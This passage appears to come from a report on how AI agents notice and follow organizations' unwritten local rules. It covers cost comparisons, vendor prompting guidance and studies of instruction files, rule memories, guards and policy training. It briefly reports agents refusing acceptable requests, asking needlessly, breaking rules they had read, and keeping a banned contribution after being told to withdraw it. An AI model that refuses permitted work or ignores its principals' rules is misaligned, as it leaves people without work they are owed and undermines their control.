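An agent that suspects that a local rule exists can ask someone before acting, look for the rule before acting, or proceed and flag its assumption. To compare these policies, suppose that searching the shared drive costs €1 and finds the firm's approval rule half the time, whether or not that rule is unusual. Asking the finance manager still costs €4 and works 90% of the time. A flag costs €0.25 to write and read, and there is a 50% chance that someone who knows the rule sees it in time to reverse the payment.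 Reversing the payment costs €5.

The table gives the expected total cost of each policy, including any remaining losses, when the chance of a departure is 5%.

| Policy | If a breach costs €50 | If a breach costs €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent default | €2.50 | €10.00 |
| Ask first | €4.25 | €5.00 |
| Look it up; if the search fails, pay | €2.25 | €6.00 |
| Look it up; if the search fails, ask | €3.13 | €3.50 |
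| Pay and flag, if the payment is reversible | €1.63 | €5.38 |
| Pay and flag, if the payment is irreversible | €2.75 | €10.25 |

Flagging is the cheapest policy when the breach is minor and someone can reverse the payment, but this depends heavily on people reading the flags. If only one in ten flags reached the right person in time, flagging the €50 breach would cost €2.53, slightly more than saying nothing. This could happen if the agent flagged everything it did.

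In the other cases, the best first step is to look the rule up. This costs less than asking the finance manager about every payment because it avoids half the questions. If the search fails, the agent should still pay when the risk is a €50 breach that nobody can reverse, because asking would cost more than it saved. For a €200 breach, it should ask.

Asking first is best when the rule probably isn't written down, since a search with no chance of succeeding would only add €1 to the cost of asking. Asking is also attractive when someone who knows the rule is already in the conversation and can answer in a few seconds.

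All three policies depend on the agent noticing that it is making an assumption. A company could reduce this dependence by having the agent always report how many approvals it relied on, even when it has no doubts.

### What developers tell their agents

Developers give similar advice without numbers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. They should first try to fill gaps from the context or trusted sources, such as a file search, and ask the user only if they are still uncertain. When a question would be trivial, OpenAI prefers that the model state an assumption the user can correct. For example, if someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant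 another Rochester.

This order agrees with the table for most reversible actions. OpenAI also warns that too many requests for confirmation could train users to approve everything automatically. A finance manager who has approved 50 routine payments may not read the question about the 51st, so unnecessary questions can reduce *s* for the important ones. An agent can ask less often by combining questions. In OpenAI's example of a business trip, the model lists the dates, hotel area, budget and other assumptions in a single message before it books anything. An invoice agent could similarly confirm a new client's approval rule, payment dates and currency together.

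OpenAI wants more caution with irreversible actions, such as financial transactions, where acting on a wrong assumption could be impossible to undo. It also suggests making actions easier to reverse. For example, a model asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead. An invoice agent could schedule the €900 payment for the next morning and flag it now. The expected cost of a €200 breach in the table would then fall from €10.25 to €5.38.

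But the invoice is a difficult case under these instructions, because OpenAI also tells models that they don't need to pause for approval of steps that are logically necessary to fulfill a request, and a request to pay an invoice plainly requires a payment. Even if the agent did pause, OpenAI asks it only to explain what information it will send, who will receive it, and whether anything seems suspicious. The colleague could confirm all of that without realizing that the payment needed a second signature, so the agent would also have to say that it was relying on one approval.

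Most of this guidance concerns uncertainty about what the user wants. The colleague does want the invoice paid, so an agent could understand the request and still break the firm's rule. OpenAI also tells models to assume by default that users have the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person. This avoids many pointless questions, but an agent that assumed the same about companies would follow the default norm even where a company's rule differs.

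OpenAI's prompting guides for developers differ in how much they encourage models to ask questions. The *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes an optional prompt for developers who want the model to act more autonomously. It forbids the model to hand a task back because of uncertainty or to ask a person to confirm its assumptions. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* includes a prompt for ambiguous requests that tells the model either to ask one to three precise questions or to offer two to three interpretations with labeled assumptions. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has a sample prompt that allows a question only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk.

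More recent advice separates reversible from irreversible actions more clearly. Under a sample instruction in OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, the agent keeps working and flags its assumptions, stopping for clarification only if the scope changes significantly, it can't continue, the user has a decision to make, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask where they would have made an assumption. The same page gives developers a prompt to make it act on its own more often, except when a step is clearly destructive or irreversible.

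That exception may not protect the two-signature firm. Many local rules concern actions that look harmless and easy to undo, such as entering a priority of 1 in a task list where 4 is the highest. The entry can be corrected, but only after someone notices the mistake, and an agent following such a prompt could make hundreds of these entries before then.

Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to setting strict rules and decision procedures. A firm that wants a Claude-based agent to check a rule whenever the possible loss exceeds a set amount would probably have to state that amount in its own instructions.

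A few sentences in the system prompt can encourage or forbid questions, so a tester should use the same prompt that the agent will have at work. An agent that asks about most departures under a neutral prompt might ask about almost none under the optional GPT-5 prompt. The silence could then be due to the developer's instruction rather than a failure to recognize the departures.

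## How to make agents notice and check

The firm can most easily keep the agent from silently defaulting to the general norm on the €900 invoice by giving it the two-signature rule before it starts work. The agent then has nothing to notice and only has to follow the rule. The firm needs other remedies for rules that nobody thought to supply and for rules that the agent was given but breaks anyway.

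### Put the rule in an instruction file

Many software projects already supply local rules in a plain-text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using four agents and 138 real tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written one. The developers' files raised the share of tasks completed by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Model-written files didn't help either, and they raised costs by 20% to 23%.

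*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in 288 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code completed 53.3% of its tasks without the context file and 55.6% with it, while OpenAI's Codex completed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But when Khatri examined the near misses, he found mistakes of skill. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that retried after a failure, a mistake that no fact about the project would have prevented.

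These scores measure whether the code works, and working code can still break a project's conventions. The agents' choice of tools is better evidence of whether they follow local rules. Agents used uv, a program for installing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. Khatri's agents also seemed to heed a warning in one project's file that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per task with the file and 3.67 times without it. That comparison covers only a few tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact.

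Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include in a rules file only what an agent couldn't get from the project's other documentation, such as unusual conventions. A deployer can find what to include by running typical tasks without the rules and noting where the agent's defaults are wrong for the organization. For example, *Do They Do as They Are Told?* cites research in which 36% of agents' commits that changed tests added mocks (stand-ins for real components), compared with 26% of other commits that changed tests. A project that avoids mocks therefore has good reason to include that convention in its file.

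An outdated instruction file can be worse than none. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which the file no longer matched the project's code. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs. One extra sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The equivalent at the invoice firm would be an agent that still holds every payment for a second signature months after the firm dropped the requirement.

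An instruction file handles the first step, suspecting that a rule exists, by stating the rule, but it can't make the agent obey. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that the file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed its rules, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed. This failure appears in the agent's log as a rule in the context and an action that contradicts it. Reorganizing the file probably won't fix it, since McMillan, also cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found that file structure had no detectable effect on compliance in 1,650 Claude Code sessions.

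### Keep the rules in an organizational memory

A large company has too many rules for one file, and if each team writes its own, the versions will diverge. Kirchdorfer and colleagues at SAP Signavio propose a shared *organizational memory* for all agents. A program extracts rules from policies and procedures and stores each one separately, with its source, when it applies, the action it requires and its purpose. It also adds tags, such as "purchase requisition" or "procurement." Another component checks new rules against existing ones for duplicates and conflicts, and a person approves the changes.

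When an agent starts a task, it sends a description of the situation to a retriever, which filters the rules by tag and then selects the relevant ones. This mainly helps the agent find the rule. For example, the document search missed the cost-center rule, but the memory marks it as applying to all purchase requests.

To test the design, the researchers wrote nine documents for an invented company. Five covered procurement and contained 11 rules on matters such as approval thresholds and restricted suppliers. The other four were distractors from departments such as human resources. The agent then received ten requests from employees. It had to create a purchase request with the right material, quantity and vendor, or refuse if the purchase would break a rule. Some requests complied, some broke one rule, and some required the agent to combine several rules. The table shows how often it reached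 the right outcome.

| What the agent could draw on | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company rules | 30% | 30% |
| Five passages from a document search | 70% | 80% |
| Organizational memory | 88% | 95% |

There were only ten requests, so solving one more every time would add 10 points, and the memory's lead over the search could come from two requests like the one for notebooks. The researchers also left out an obvious comparison, an agent with all the documents in view, because they said this wouldn't scale to a real company. With only 11 rules, that agent might have done as well as the one with the memory. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that companies need this particular design.

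The memory's remaining errors were mostly the needless refusals mentioned earlier, which reviewers can find quickly with matched items. The memory stores the conditions separately from the action, so a reviewer can then narrow an overly broad rule once for every agent. The memory will still lack any rule that nobody wrote down. Kirchdorfer and colleagues suggest treating repeated corrections by staff as candidates for new rules, so several reversed payments might eventually lead someone to record the two-signature rule. Their experiment used only documents and didn't test this.

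### Tell the agent when to look

A deployer who can't supply every rule can prompt the agent to check. The usual instruction is some version of "ask if anything is unclear." Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested three strengths of this instruction on programming tasks that were either complete or missing important details. The mild prompt told agents they could ask questions, the firmer one told them to make sure they had all the necessary information before proceeding, and the strongest told them asking was critical to success. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the share of complete tasks on which it asked needlessly.

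| Model | Mild prompt | Firmer prompt | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The strongest prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 better in both respects. It made Llama ask about nearly everything, made DeepSeek ask less, and had no effect on Qwen. If one task in ten were incomplete, about three in four of Claude Sonnet 4's interruptions under this prompt would be justified, but only one in ten of Llama's. These models are old, but the differences between them suggest that deployers should test a prompt on the model they plan to use and include complete tasks in the test.

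Even a prompt that works well here may do little for local rules, because it depends on the agent finding something unclear. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for Codex users, recommends telling agents to ask about any undefined domain-specific term. An agent with that instruction would probably ask about "FZ" but not "Trademarks".

 

A more specific reminder that local rules exist has mixed results. Yang, He and Zhou (2026, *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*) gave four coding agents 106 issues from 49 open-source projects with rules about AI-written contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs, and they had not opened it in 242 of their 248 violations.

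The researchers then added one sentence telling agents that their contributions had to comply with the project's AI policy. In projects that require contributors to disclose AI use, disclosure rose from 40% to 60% for GPT-5.5 and from 17% to 31% for GPT-5.3-Codex. It stayed at 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 23% to 14% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Quoting the rule itself raised disclosure to 60–77% for the first three models but left DeepSeek at 20%. Each figure comes from about 30 runs, so small changes mean little. The paper's introduction describes the reminder as far more effective than these results show.

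The reminder told agents that a policy existed, but not where to find it or when to open it. A better prompt would tie the look-up to an action, so that it doesn't depend on doubt. The deployer first needs a list of the kinds of rule that vary locally. For software, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found rules about code conventions in 74.4% of the repositories it examined and rules about building and delivering software in 72.6%. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) adds dependencies, external systems, testing and naming. For office work, the failures in earlier sections suggest these:

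- who can approve an action, and how many approvals it needs
- what familiar terms mean in the organization's contracts, reports and databases
- which end of a numerical scale is high
- spending limits, validity periods and the day on which a week starts
- what has to accompany a request, such as a cost center
- what the organization forbids outright

The invoice agent's prompt could then read: "Before releasing a payment, open the payments policy and quote the clause on approvals. If you can't find one, ask the finance manager." The prompt asks for a quotation because an agent's own explanation of a local term is a poor substitute for the source. The deployer should also repeat the instruction in each request, since the agents that Xu and colleagues tested mostly stopped following a standing instruction to read the documentation.

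This kind of prompt deliberately makes the agent check before every payment, even at firms where one approval is enough, so it suits quick look-ups better than questions to busy people. A skipped check is easy to see in the log, which will show a payment with no look-up before it. If the deployer left a kind of rule off the list, the omission is harder to detect, because the agent will have followed its instructions.

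### Give detection to a separate component

An agent that is busy with a task may not stop to consider what it has assumed. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) therefore had one agent monitor the record of what had happened so far and look for missing information, while another explored the project and edited the code. They tested this arrangement on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues, with important details missing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it resolved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

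*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports further results from a revised version of the paper. Claude resolved 70.4% of the tasks when it had the full descriptions. Missing details lowered that to 54.8% when it couldn't ask questions, a loss of 15.6 points. The single agent recovered 6.4 of those points by asking questions, and the divided system recovered 14.6. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already committed to an approach, while the divided system asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages.

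The divided system also seems to have been selective about when to ask. It asked questions on 68.8% of tasks. On the rest it resolved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% that Claude resolved without being able to ask, so it lost little by not asking. Kimi K2.6, an open model, reached the same overall score in the divided system but asked on 87% of tasks, averaging 8.7 questions each time compared with Claude's 3.1. The share of tasks resolved therefore doesn't show deployers how often a system interrupts people.

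The second agent requires extra model calls, so some of the improvement may come from the additional computation rather than the division of labor. Every task was also missing details, so the results don't measure how often the system would interrupt someone who had given complete instructions.

The separate component can catch a cue to a local rule, such as the second signature line on the payment form, that the agent missed while working on something else. But if nothing in view suggests a special rule, a second model has no more evidence than the first. The component could be more useful if the deployer had it list the assumptions behind each irreversible action instead of looking for gaps. Listing "This payment assumes that one approval is enough" helps even when the component has no evidence against the assumption, because another step can look up whether it is true. The component fails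 if it omits that assumption or lists it only after the payment.

### Train the policy into the model

Earlier experiments trained models in the general skills of asking better questions and inferring hidden norms. A company can instead train a model on its own policies, so that the prompt doesn't have to include them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *internalization* in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*. They mainly want to cut the cost of companies' policy prompts, which they report can reach about 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

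In their method, a language model first sorts the policy into facts, rules of behavior and conditional rules. It then writes paraphrases and questions with answers for the facts, examples of good conduct for the rules of behavior, and many invented cases, each with the correct result, for the conditional rules. An airline's baggage policy, for instance, might yield hundreds of bookings by customers with different memberships and ticket classes, each with the correct fee. The target model trains on this text and then on complete examples of tasks.

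The method concentrates on conditional rules because models have trouble with them even when the policy is in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this with artificial policies of varying complexity. Qwen-3-32B succeeded 83% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84% when policies had three kinds of task and one level of conditions. Their success rates fell to 11% and 0% with 12 kinds of task and conditions nested three deep. Training on task examples alone required a lot of data and worked poorly on complex policies. Adding the generated text improved Qwen's results by up to 41% when examples were scarce and up to 22% when policies were complex, and it shortened prompts by up to 97.3%.

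A short identifier replaces the policy in the prompt, and the model learns to associate each identifier with one set of rules. Each set of rules then applies only when its identifier is present. An agent that works for two firms can receive one identifier for the firm that requires two signatures and another for the firm that requires one. But some other system has to choose the identifier, and if it chooses the wrong one, the agent will confidently apply the wrong firm's rule.

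Policy changes are the main difficulty. When the firm edits a document, an agent that reads the document gets the new rule immediately. A trained model keeps the old rule in its weights until someone retrains it on newly generated text. Until then, the old rule works like a default norm, with no cue that it is out of date. Liu and colleagues tested whether their models could cope when a policy was overridden or substituted, and report better results than their baseline. A firm might therefore be able to put a correction in the prompt until the next round of training, but someone would have to remember to write it.

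Training works best for long, stable policies that an agent uses constantly. It corrects how the agent finds and applies the rule, but it makes failures harder to diagnose because the log no longer contains the clause the agent relied on. A cluster of errors that begins on the date of a policy change is one sign that the agent is using an outdated rule.

### Check the action in code

The last remedy works even if the agent ignores everything it has read. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) describes a system that translates policy documents into small programs called *guards* before the agent starts work, and attaches each guard to the tools it concerns. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, the guard runs first and blocks the action if it would break a rule. At the two-signature firm, a guard on the payment tool would count the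 signatures in the firm's records and block any payment with fewer than two.

Zwerdling and colleagues report encouraging but preliminary results on simulated airline customer service. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports results for a similar guard on τ²-bench, a later version of the airline test. This guard checked every attempted change against compiled rules and the current database. If a change broke a rule, the guard returned an ordinary error message, so the agent could try something else. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks in τ²-bench require the agent to refuse a request that violates policy, and others require it to make the right change.

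The guard blocked 33 actions in 24 conversations, including 14 cancellations of ineligible tickets and 8 compensation payments of the wrong amount. The agent's success rate rose by 15 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26), and the share of conversations with a wrongful change fell by 19 points (8 to 30). The agent succeeded in both of two attempts on 44% of tasks, up from 26%. These are large improvements for a remedy that leaves the model unchanged, though the intervals are wide and the customers were simulated.

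Software projects provide similar evidence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md files into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

Guards should block forbidden actions, not just warn about them. When an agent in Yang and colleagues' study broke a rule, the researchers sent it one message that named the clause and asked for a correction. Agents that had skipped required checks then ran them in 90% to 100% of cases. But agents that had contributed to a project that bans AI-written code withdrew the contribution in at most 23% of cases, and GPT-5.5 kept it in all 30. They may have kept it because a user had asked for the work.

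A guard is only as good as its translation of the policy. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted guards for airline, retail and telecom policies, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the drafts by hand. The resulting 45 rules covered 43 tools. Two were stricter than the original policy, so they could block permitted actions. The guards also covered only the part of each policy that a tool can enforce. *PolicyGuard* (2026) explains that a program can check some rules from the details of an action, but others depend on the conversation or on an earlier look-up. For example, one airline rule requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes from the customer. PolicyGuard uses a second model to check such requirements, but that model can also make mistakes.

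A guard can't enforce a rule its author doesn't know, but it can require the agent to look the rule up. For example, the payment tool could block payments until the agent has opened the client's payments policy in the current session. The guard's author needs to know only that approval rules vary, and the agent doesn't need to suspect that this client's rule is unusual. If the client has never written its rule down, the agent will find nothing about approvals in the policy and will still need to ask the finance manager.

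### Matching remedies to failures

The table lists the remedy to try first for each failure and the sign that it isn't working.

| Observed failure | Remedy to try first | Sign that the remedy is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never looks for a rule | Put known rules in its instructions; require a look-up before certain actions | The log shows the action with no look-up before it |
| A search misses a rule that applies to everything | Store rules with their scope in an organizational memory | The rule is missing from what the agent received |
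| A familiar word or scale hides a local meaning | Supply the organization's own definition | The agent explains the term in its own words |
| The agent relies on a rule that has changed | Update the shared source and require a fresh look-up | Errors cluster after the date of the change |
| The agent overlooks a visible gap or asks too late | Have a separate component list assumptions before each irreversible action | The assumption is missing or appears after the action |
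| The agent asks about everything | Replace general encouragement to ask with look-ups for named kinds of rule | It still asks people as often on matched items as on departures |
| The agent refuses acceptable requests | Narrow the scope of the stored rule or guard | Matched items still fail |
| The agent misapplies nested conditions | Calculate the result in code, or train on worked cases | Errors increase with the number of conditions |
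| The agent reads a rule and breaks it | Block the action with a guard | The forbidden action goes through another tool |
| The agent breaks a rule that nobody wrote down | Ask someone who knows, then record the answer; if nobody can explain the rule, try a module that infers norms | Staff keep reversing the same kind of action |
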